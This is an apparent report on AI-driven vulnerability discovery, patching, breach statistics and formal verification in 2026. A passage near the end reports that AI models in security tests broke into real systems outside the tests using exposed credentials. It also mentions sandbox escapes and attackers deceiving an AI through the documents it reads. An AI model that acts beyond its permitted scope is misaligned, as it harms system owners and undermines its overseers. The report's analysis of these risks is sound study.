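If the model of rising search effort is right, a defender who searches nearly everything should leave attackers with few zero-days. In 2026, AI made it possible to test this on a large scale. That April, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

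Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software within about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent deserved the high or critical rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

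### Finding outran fixing

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 fixes, according to a copy of its public dashboard that Openwall (2026) saved. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 fixes. The share fixed had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still open had tripled to about 4,460. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates from Anthropic's models.

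Even these counts are unreliable. In September, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's itemized ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic withholds details from the ledger until a disclosure deadline passes, which may explain some of the gap. In November, several totals fell because many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

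The shortage was mainly of people. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A superhuman defender would not lack labor, but it might still find patching flaws harder than finding them. Schneier suspects this is true of AI in general, because a fix needs wider testing and a better understanding of the whole program. A fix that breaks something else also makes the defender's systems less available.

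### The year's totals

Publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

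Clubic also reports that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. Because the number of recorded flaws rose from roughly 48,000 in 2025 to 100,000, a steady share implies that attackers exploited about twice as many flaws as the year before, 1,400 compared with about 670.

None of this shows how many flaws remain. Totals could reach record highs because defenders are using up a limited supply, or because the supply is practically endless and defenders are finding flaws faster. Changes in record-keeping also distort the totals. In April, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, covered 316 bugs with three entries in the public catalog. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so the same work would produce 316 entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that catalog counts are an unreliable measure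 of security, partly because companies do not have to list flaws they discover themselves.

### One browser, several models

Repeated searches of a single program are more informative, and Firefox has had several. Anthropic chose it as a hard test because it is one of the most thoroughly tested open-source projects.

The first search used Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor to Mythos Preview. It produced 112 reports in two weeks and led Mozilla to fix 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in one April release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of these as high severity, meaning that normal behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, including those found by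 other methods, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Some of the jump from 22 to 271 came from more intensive searching, so it doesn't by itself show that the stronger model had reached a deep layer of harder flaws. After the first search, Mozilla's engineers built a system that ran many searches in parallel, each confined to one file. They essentially told the model that this part of the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Mozilla had already found many previously unknown flaws by running Opus 4.6 in this system before Mythos Preview arrived.

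Later searches have found fewer flaws, but still many. Firefox 159, released in October, contained 167 security fixes. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes them to searches with OpenAI's tools. In November OpenAI announced that its specialized model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of the 81 may also be among the 167.

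The work of fixing vulnerabilities has not decreased. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Firefox's engineers now spend 27 percent of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. It also reports that Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June.

### How much is left?

If Chauvin is right that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did. Chauvin's main reason for the estimate is that nobody had searched most of this code before, so the model was finding flaws that were easy to find. Chauvin also cites the eyeballvul benchmark as evidence that severe flaws tend to be superficial.

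The ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, is even more optimistic. It guesses, without offering a calculation, that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as much as 95 percent of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026.

The opposing view is that each stronger model will find subtler flaws. Chauvin calls this view reasonable, and Schneier lists it among the unknowns that will decide the contest. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, rejects a strong version of it. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying that Mozilla does not expect future models to find entirely new forms of vulnerability. But stronger models could still find more flaws of familiar kinds, where a longer chain of events leads to the error.

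The Firefox figures allow a rough check of Chauvin's estimate. If the 180 high-severity flaws from April were 70 to 80 percent of the total, between 45 and 77 were left. GPT-6 Cyber alone has since found 81, and other searches have presumably found more. The estimate therefore looks somewhat high for Firefox, but it could still be right for several reasons. Chauvin also counts flaws that earlier tools had found, which makes the total larger and leaves more to find. Mozilla had searched only selected parts of the browser, and its developers have added new code since April. The prediction that later models would find fewer old flaws than Mythos Preview has held up in Firefox so far.

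Firefox may also fit Chauvin's argument unusually poorly, because browsers offer many opportunities for two kinds of error that Chauvin lists among the exceptions. These are timing errors and "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Of the 12 bug reports that Mozilla published as examples, five describe use-after-free errors, and two of those five also depend on timing. Web applications, where many severe flaws come from using visitors' input without checking it, could run out of vulnerabilities sooner.

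A more capable attacker can also make known bugs more dangerous. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox bugs were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). The model also built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model with the same tools. Anthropic saw a similar jump when it tested its models on a set of known Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

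The number of usable flaws can therefore grow even if the number of coding errors stays the same. Mozilla's sensible response is to assume that any memory error might be exploitable and fix it without waiting for proof. A defender who does this consistently has less to fear from an attacker with better exploits, but has to fix far more bugs.

Some of the best results in Firefox came from changing its design rather than finding bugs. Human researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines code from web pages, by tampering with shared template objects that more privileged code relied on. Mozilla responded by making those objects unchangeable by default. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts at the same kind of escape, and the change had blocked them. The ISRG likewise mentions rare projects so carefully designed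 and tested that AI finds little in them. In both cases, the protection doesn't depend on how many bugs a search has missed. Proving code correct instead of patching it takes the same idea further.

### Measuring what remains

One test is to have successive models search the same unchanged program with the same budget and count the new flaws each one finds. If the counts fall quickly even as the models improve, the supply is running out. The Firefox searches don't meet these conditions, because the code, the search system and the amount of searching all changed between models. But the old versions of Firefox still exist, so OpenAI could run GPT-6 Cyber on the version from just before the April fixes and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds and how many others it adds. Anthropic could do the same with Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls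 Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that this model is better at finding vulnerabilities.

Overlap between independent searches would give an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they cannot see all at once. If one search finds n₁ flaws, a second finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the searches find 200 and 150 flaws, with 120 in common. The estimated total is 250, and the searches have found 230 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered. If they had only 30 in common, the estimate would be 1,000 flaws, of which 680 would remain undiscovered.

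The formula assumes that finding a flaw in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, and a flaw that neither model can recognize doesn't enter the calculation. A low estimate from two very different searchers would be much better evidence that few flaws remain than a low estimate from two versions of Claude.

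*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), provides a historical baseline for overlap. It examined more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The underlying flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years after their first discovery, and outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. An attacker in that period could expect to keep most of the zero-days they collected for years.

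If AI searches are exhausting the supply, stockpiles should now be losing their value much faster than that. Garrity found a small sign of this in Anthropic's ledger, where 18 flaws had been fixed by somebody else before Anthropic reported them. That is about one for every eleven fixed flaws in the ledger, and Anthropic had held these findings for less than a year. But the sample is tiny and covers only flaws whose details Anthropic had revealed. Repeating RAND's measurement on a stockpile from before 2026 would give much better evidence, although the owners of such stockpiles have little reason to publish the result.

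### How a fix can help the attacker

An attacker can learn about a flaw from its published fix by comparing the old and new versions of the program and working out what was wrong with the lines that changed. The ISRG notes that attackers can compare compiled programs as well, so keeping the source code closed gives limited protection.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit used to take skill and time. The developers in RAND's study needed a median of 22 days. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, produced working exploits for about $1,000 each. It did so for six Firefox releases, using fixes that were already visible in the browser's public code but had not yet reached users. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, which leaves less time for such attacks.

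Staying quiet about a fix doesn't reliably keep the flaw secret. Techzine reports that the discoverer of Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw, had to publish it in a hurry because a third party had already worked it out from the developers' unannounced fix.

The largest case of the year involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. On October 21, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The developers had to publish the fixes to protect anyone, but doing so also showed attackers where to look on websites that had not yet updated. The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organizations to list all their PHP systems and patch them immediately, starting with those exposed to the internet,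 EconoTimes reported.

Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. They gave up some availability to protect the integrity of their systems. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Defenders avoided the worst in those first days, though it is hard to tell how much of this was due to fast patching and how much to sites limiting access.

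A superhuman attacker might turn a fix into an exploit within minutes. An equally capable defender can protect itself by installing the fix on its own machines before anyone else sees it, and if it writes its own software, it never has to publish the fix. The danger is greatest for defenders that rely on public software and learn of each fix when the attacker does, and for the many organizations that cannot patch quickly or at all.

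In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier expects a more dangerous short term, because many systems never receive patches and because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. Keeping Mythos Preview private gave defenders only limited extra time, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that a publicly available OpenAI model was comparable. In the long run, though, Schneier expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because each fixed flaw is gone for good and AI will learn to write more secure software and remove flaws before release.

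The events of 2026 support the first half of this forecast better than the second, because nearly all the flaws in these counts were in software already in use. The long-term advantage depends on new code having few flaws. Mozilla said in May that it intended to have AI scan each change as it enters Firefox's code. The number of severe flaws that later models find in code written after that point will test Schneier's endgame better than the number they find in twenty-year-old code.

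## How much insecurity comes from human error?

Bug hunts address only one way attackers get in. Attackers also talk employees into giving them access, or log in with stolen passwords. An AI system that wrote its own software and ran its own data center would have no employees to fool and no passwords for anyone to reuse, so some of today's insecurity should disappear. How much would disappear depends heavily on what counts as human error.

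### Counting human error

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and finds a "human element" in 62 percent of them. A breach here means someone unauthorized obtained data, so attacks that only knock a system offline don't count. The share ranges from 54 percent in healthcare to 68 percent in education, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

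Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) defines a breach as having a human element if it could progress only because a person unintentionally played some part, for example by answering a call or opening an attachment. Deliberate theft by insiders doesn't count. Neither does a fully automated attack that exploits a software flaw, although Verizon concedes in a footnote that people wrote the flawed software. If writing flawed software or patching it late also counted, the share would be close to 100 percent.

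Verizon's 2025 breakdown of the human element in breaches, as reproduced by the internet intelligence company DomainTools, lists credential abuse at 32 percent, deception at 23 percent, errors at 14 percent, and opening or downloading malicious software at 7 percent. These add up to 76 percent, more than the overall figure of 60 percent, because one breach can fall into several categories. For example, if an employee types a password into a fake login page and the thief then uses it, the breach counts as both deception and credential abuse.

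Verizon also sorts breaches by the attacker's first step, leaving out errors and deliberate misuse. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, similarly assigns one way in to each case it investigated in 2025 where it could identify one.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | 6% |
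| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Everything else | 34% | 42% |

The categories don't match exactly. Mandiant's phishing figure, for example, covers only email, while Verizon's includes text messages. The figures also cover only the first step of an attack. Attackers began with stolen credentials in 13 percent of Verizon's cases but used them at some stage in 39 percent. The 13 percent would have been 16 if Verizon had not started tracking live deception separately.

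Deception and stolen credentials account for 35 percent of attackers' first steps in Verizon's data and 26 percent in Mandiant's. Mandiant's "everything else" category includes another 8 percent from malicious or hijacked websites and 6 percent from insiders, which brings the share involving people to 40 percent. On these figures, attackers first get in through people somewhat more often than through software flaws.

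A defender with no staff wouldn't necessarily suffer 40 percent fewer breaches, because attackers tend to use the easiest way in, and many would try another if that one closed. The shift can apparently be large. SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for only 6 percent of Mandiant's cloud cases, while phishing by voice or email, stolen credentials and insiders accounted for 68 percent. A likely reason is that cloud providers maintain much of the software themselves, which leaves customers' logins as the easier target. Attackers would presumably concentrate on the software if the defender had no staff.

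### Deception, credentials and configuration

A defender without employees can't be breached by deceiving one. Mandiant describes a criminal group that phoned help desks, posed as employees, and asked for password resets and changes to multi-factor authentication. Verizon describes attackers who flood an employee's inbox with spam, then pose as the help desk in a chat message and offer to fix the problem if the employee shares access to the computer. A defender without employees would also face no insider threats. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers, and criminals had bribed some of the others for their credentials.

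But someone still has to be able to give the AI orders, and an attacker could deceive or impersonate that person. An attacker could also try to deceive the AI through the messages and documents it reads. Autonomous defense therefore leaves attackers fewer people and systems to deceive, and the defender can guard those more closely.

Credentials are harder to get rid of because machines use them too. Programs identify themselves to each other with keys and tokens, strings of characters that work much like passwords. Verizon describes a campaign in which attackers stole tokens that connected a sales application, Salesloft Drift, to its customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens to copy the customers' data. Adding more programs and AI agents would create more credentials of this kind.

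An AI could manage credentials far better than people do, making them a much smaller security problem. In Verizon's 2025 data, organizations took a median of 94 days to deal with keys and other secrets they had leaked in code repositories. If every key expired after 15 minutes, a leaked one would be useful for about one nine-thousandth of that time. A fast attacker could still do a lot in 15 minutes. Mandiant has seen one criminal group break in and hand its access to another in under 30 seconds. Risk would also become more concentrated in the system that issues the new keys, making it an extremely valuable target.

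Verizon attributes about 8 percent of breaches to errors such as sending data to the wrong recipient, losing a device, or putting a database online without access controls. Security researchers often discover the exposed databases, so some of these breaches may involve no attacker. Misconfiguration matters more to the contest between attackers and defenders when it gives attackers who already have a foothold more access than they should have. Verizon found that fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in cloud systems run by companies' outside suppliers took almost eight months.

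Some errors occur because cloud services have so many permissions that a busy administrator can hardly work out which ones an account needs. An AI could compare each program's permissions with what the program does and remove any it doesn't use, every hour if necessary. This should eliminate most careless settings, but not mistakes about what a program ought to be allowed to do, which are mistakes in the specification.

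### Late patching

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the catalog flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median fix took 43 days. The previous edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report estimated that attackers begin mass exploitation a median of five days after a flaw becomes public.

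More effort by human teams has done little to speed up fixes in the first days after a flaw is detected, when the danger is greatest. Verizon analyzed more than a billion records from 2022 to 2025 and found that 60 to 70 percent of these flaws were still open a week after detection in every year, while the number of detected cases grew almost eightfold. A superhuman defender could remove most of this delay, but it would still need time to test each fix.

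It is less clear how many break-ins this would prevent. Verizon identified a group of flaws that attackers exploit almost every day, and 80 percent of them had been public since before 2024. Prompt patching would block attacks on those. But the three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days. At least four groups probably exploited one of them, in business software made by SAP, before SAP released a fix in April, so even instant patching would not have stopped them. It would have stopped the six other groups that exploited the flaw after the fix was released.

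### One class of coding mistake

Memory safety is the best-measured case of developers making a human mistake nearly impossible. C and C++ let programmers manage memory directly, so a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that should be off limits. The unchecked message length described earlier is one such mistake.

Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that memory errors caused about 70 percent of 912 serious security bugs fixed in Google's browser project since 2015. Microsoft engineers said in February 2019 that for the previous 12 years, about 70 percent of the company's security updates had addressed memory errors, according to Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety*. That steady share suggests that telling skilled programmers to be careful does little to prevent these errors.

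Google shifted more of the new code in Android, its phone operating system, to Rust. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects most code that could misuse memory. The finished program also stops if it tries to write past the end of a block of memory. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, according to Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

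By then Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The ratio is 5,000 to 1, but Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x", which is sensible because a rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find flaws in it.

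The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, which allows operations that the compiler can't fully check. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is unsafe. At the old C and C++ rate, that much code would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Android's memory manager would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the one actual flaw anyway, because it places guard zones around larger blocks of memory.

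Many of the same engineers write both languages at Google, so the improvement probably comes much more from the tool than from better programmers. Ordinary Rust mostly prevents memory errors even when people write the code, whereas an AI could still make them in C. For an AI defender, choosing tools that rule out such mistakes is therefore more important than replacing the programmer.

Removing memory errors leaves other kinds of flaws. If 70 of 100 serious flaws disappear, an attacker still has 30 and may need only one. Mandiant describes the SAP flaw as improper authorization and another of its three most exploited flaws, in Oracle's business software, as improper authentication. Both programs gave access to people who should not have had it. Rust would not prevent this, because its compiler cannot determine who is supposed to have access.

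### Why defenders hold back

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders can't hand over to AI quickly, even if it could eliminate many human mistakes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument, which starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical while defenders' are all political.

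An exploit either works or doesn't, so an attacker's AI can try things, discard what fails and continue without supervision. Defensive work often has no clear signal of success. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each risky action and answer for it, which keeps defense at human speed.

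Many organizations neglect even basic precautions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor login, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. The paper suggests that this neglect may be a reasonable risk. If robbing a small company takes $20,000 worth of skilled labor and brings in $5,000, criminals will leave it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the company becomes worth attacking even though nothing about it has changed. The paper predicts that many such companies will invest in security only after serious damage.

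Most of these problems would not arise between two AI systems with no human staff. Training, staffing and office politics would no longer matter, and the assumption that both sides have similar resources rules out neglect. Old software could remain a problem if the AI defender inherited it, but a superhuman programmer could presumably replace it.

The lack of a clear signal of success would partly remain a problem, since a defender can't directly observe that nobody has broken in. But it can attack a copy of its own system. Each attack either works or doesn't, so the defender gets the same clear feedback as an attacker. It can also test patches on the copy before installing them. The NCSC is itself planning something similar. Computer Weekly reports that the agency envisages "red and blue agents" that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention.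 Chismon's objection therefore seems strong for 2026 and much weaker for the long run.

Acting on a live system would also remain dangerous, because no copy behaves exactly like the original. An attacker whose exploit fails usually loses some time and may be detected, while a failed repair can shut down the defender. One of Chismon's criteria for when to automate an action is whether it is reversible, and an AI that designed its own systems could make nearly every change easy to undo.

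### Mistakes by AI operators

An AI defender would also make mistakes. As Schneier observed, programs that people quickly generate with AI tend to be full of new flaws. AI agents can misuse access too. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four leading AI companies got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed credentials. These models were acting as attackers, but an AI that runs a whole data center would hold far more credentials and could do more damage if it overstepped.

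Breach statistics don't show how often AI operators make such mistakes. Verizon's seven categories of action don't distinguish an AI operator's errors from a person's, and its latest data end in October 2025. Superhuman systems should make far fewer mistakes per task than today's models, but they would also perform many more tasks. If an AI makes a thousand times as many changes per day as a human team, with a thousandth as many mistakes per change, it introduces the same number of mistakes each day.

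An AI's mistakes might also be easier to predict than those of human programmers, who go wrong in different ways. Copies of one AI could repeat the same error throughout a system, and an attacker with a similar AI could look for that error by studying the code it writes. Having a different model review each change would help, as long as the two models don't have the same blind spot.

The usual safeguard against AI mistakes is human oversight. The NCSC recommends it, along with tightly managed access and logging, for organizations that deploy autonomous agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. But a person who can correct the AI needs some way to log in, and attackers can steal that login or deceive its owner. The defender can limit the damage by allowing that person only to stop the system. An attacker who stole the login could take the system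 offline but could not use it to copy the weights.

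## What can a mathematical proof of software security guarantee?

Searching harder, choosing safer tools and removing human mistakes reduce the number of flaws in a defender's software, but the defender still doesn't know whether any are left. Formal verification can rule out the kinds of flaw it covers by providing a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specializes in verification, argues that defenders will lose if security stays a race to find bugs.

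### A proof about a 64-byte buffer

Suppose one of B's programs receives a message of n bytes and copies it into a buffer, a block of memory with 64 places numbered 0 to 63.

```
if n > 64: reject the message and stop
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Under the specification, if n is at most 64, the program must finish with the message in the first n places of the buffer and no other memory changed except its own counter i. If n is greater than 64, it must leave the memory unchanged. The theorem is that the program meets this specification for every message, whatever the memory contained beforehand.

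The proof is easy for long messages, because the first line rejects them. For the others, it uses an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The invariant is that i is at most n, the first i places of the buffer match the first i bytes of the message, and nothing else has changed. This is true at the start, when i is 0. If it is true at the top of the loop and the loop runs again, then i is less than n. Since n is at most 64, i is at most 63, and the next byte lands inside the buffer. The program then adds one to i, which makes the invariant true again. Because i grows by one each time, the loop stops at i = n, and the invariant then implies that the whole message is in the buffer.

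The theorem rules out every attack that needs this code to write outside the buffer, including ones nobody has thought of yet. An attack can still succeed when the code copies the data correctly. For example, a 50-byte message could cause whatever program reads the buffer next to take a harmful action.

Testing gives a much weaker assurance. Suppose a programmer stores the length used in the first line as a single byte, which can only hold numbers up to 255. A length of 300 wraps around to 44, so the program accepts the message and then copies all 300 bytes. Tests with messages of 0, 1, 63, 64, 65 and 200 bytes would all pass, but the proof would fail, because a wrapped length of at most 64 doesn't imply that n is at most 64. Nobody could test every message, since there are about 10¹⁵⁴ different messages of exactly 64 bytes.

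Many projects prove something weaker than this theorem, namely that a program never makes errors such as writing outside a buffer. They don't prove that it computes the right result, so a program that ignored every message would satisfy their requirements.

### The seL4 kernel

Real software is much larger than this. The best-known proof concerns seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers moved as much as possible out of the kernel, including device drivers. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification says.

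They proved this by refinement, which means showing that a detailed description of a system allows no behavior that a simpler one forbids. The simplest description of seL4 gives the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel. A second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. Later proofs connected the C code to the compiled program, and the simplest description to security properties. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) is the source of the labor figures.

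| Theorem | What it says | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows | 20.5 |
| Binary correctness | The compiled program does what the C code says | 2 |
| Authority confinement and integrity | A program can't gain permissions beyond the policy, or change anything the policy doesn't let it change | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | A program learns nothing from parts of the system that the policy closes to it | 3.4 |

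The policy in the last two rows records which components may read from, write to or send messages to which others. The integrity theorem guarantees that a component's call to the kernel can change only the parts of the system that the policy lets that component affect. This holds whatever code the component is running, even if an attacker has taken it over. Authority confinement means that the same policy still applies after the call, so the theorem's guarantee extends to the next call.

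Confidentiality is harder to prove because reading a secret leaves no trace. The proof compares two hypothetical runs of the system. Everything component P is allowed to learn about starts in the same state in both runs, and everything else may differ. After each step, the two runs must still look the same to P. If they always do, P has learned nothing about the rest. To make this true, the team had to change how seL4 chooses which group of components runs next, because that choice could have carried information between groups. seL4 now runs the groups in a fixed rotation.

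The proofs also help with availability. Functional correctness implies that the kernel never crashes, and a separate analysis found that it always responds to a signal from the hardware within 481 microseconds. These results assume that the hardware, the startup code and the handwritten assembly code work correctly. The confidentiality theorem also barely covers timing, so how long one component takes might still reveal information to another.

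The correctness proof for the seL4 kernel took about nine times as much labor as writing the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C. The security theorems took much less labor because the team could prove them about the simplest description of the kernel and use refinement to extend them to the code.

Verifying seL4 exposed bugs that testing had missed. Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and moving seL4 to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144, many of them simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification.

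But changing verified software can take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of seL4's code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. A human team that adds features every week could not keep up if each one took that much work.

### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

HACMS, the DARPA program behind Davidad's confidence about software, tried this approach on real vehicles, including Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers divided the software on its mission computer into compartments running on seL4 and restricted the messages the compartments could exchange. In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers control of one compartment and six weeks to extend their access. Kathleen Fisher, who started the program, later said the hackers could not break out of the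 compartment or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

The compartment the attackers controlled ran ordinary, unverified software. Its flaws didn't affect the rest of the helicopter, as the integrity theorem implies. Six weeks of work by human experts is weak evidence about what a superhuman attacker could do. The theorem does apply to such an attacker, so the test was mainly useful for checking the theorem's assumptions, such as that the engineers had set the permissions correctly.

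### Compilers and cryptography

A proof about source code is of limited use if the compiler translates the code incorrectly. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a proof that its translation preserves what a program does. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the labor for that proof at six person-years.

Cryptographic software suits verification because the programs are short and have exact mathematical definitions. Firefox, for example, uses code from HACL*, a verified library. But verified libraries can contain unverified parts. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the company's library, libcrux, is still only partly verified, and that the libcrux documentation lists the properties proved for each part.

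Code can compute the right function and still use encryption that an attacker can break. Proving the encryption secure takes a separate theorem, which usually shows that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) gives an example from the messaging system Signal. Anyone who could tell Signal's secret keys from random numbers by watching two users set up a conversation could also solve a problem called decisional Diffie-Hellman. The theorem covers only attackers who watch without interfering, and its security guarantee depends on the assumption that the problem is hard.

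### What AI has done to the cost

So little software is verified usually because proofs take too much labor, but AI has quickly reduced the labor required. When Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* appeared, Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the same tool, running a newer model, could be given a whole statement to prove and choose its own approach, and that it outperformed systems built specially for writing proofs.

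AI can also reproduce much of the seL4 proof. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 proof. That figure probably overstates how much labor AI could have saved, because the benchmark supplies the statements to be proved. In the largest part of the original proof, 80 percent of the effort went into establishing invariants, and people first had to work out what those invariants were.

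New software is a better test. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption, secure web connections and a chat program. AI wrote nearly all of the 77,700 lines of code, and the prover confirmed 49,280 separate statements about them. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros in AI fees. One of these took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for similar work. Including the time spent reviewing the code and preparing instructions for the agents, Philipp found that the AI version took roughly a twentieth of the human labor.

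Most of these proofs are of the weaker kind, which show only that certain errors, such as writing outside a buffer, cannot happen. Philipp's agents proved this much for the programs that handle whole exchanges between computers. They fully verified some basic components, such as the hash functions and AES encryption.

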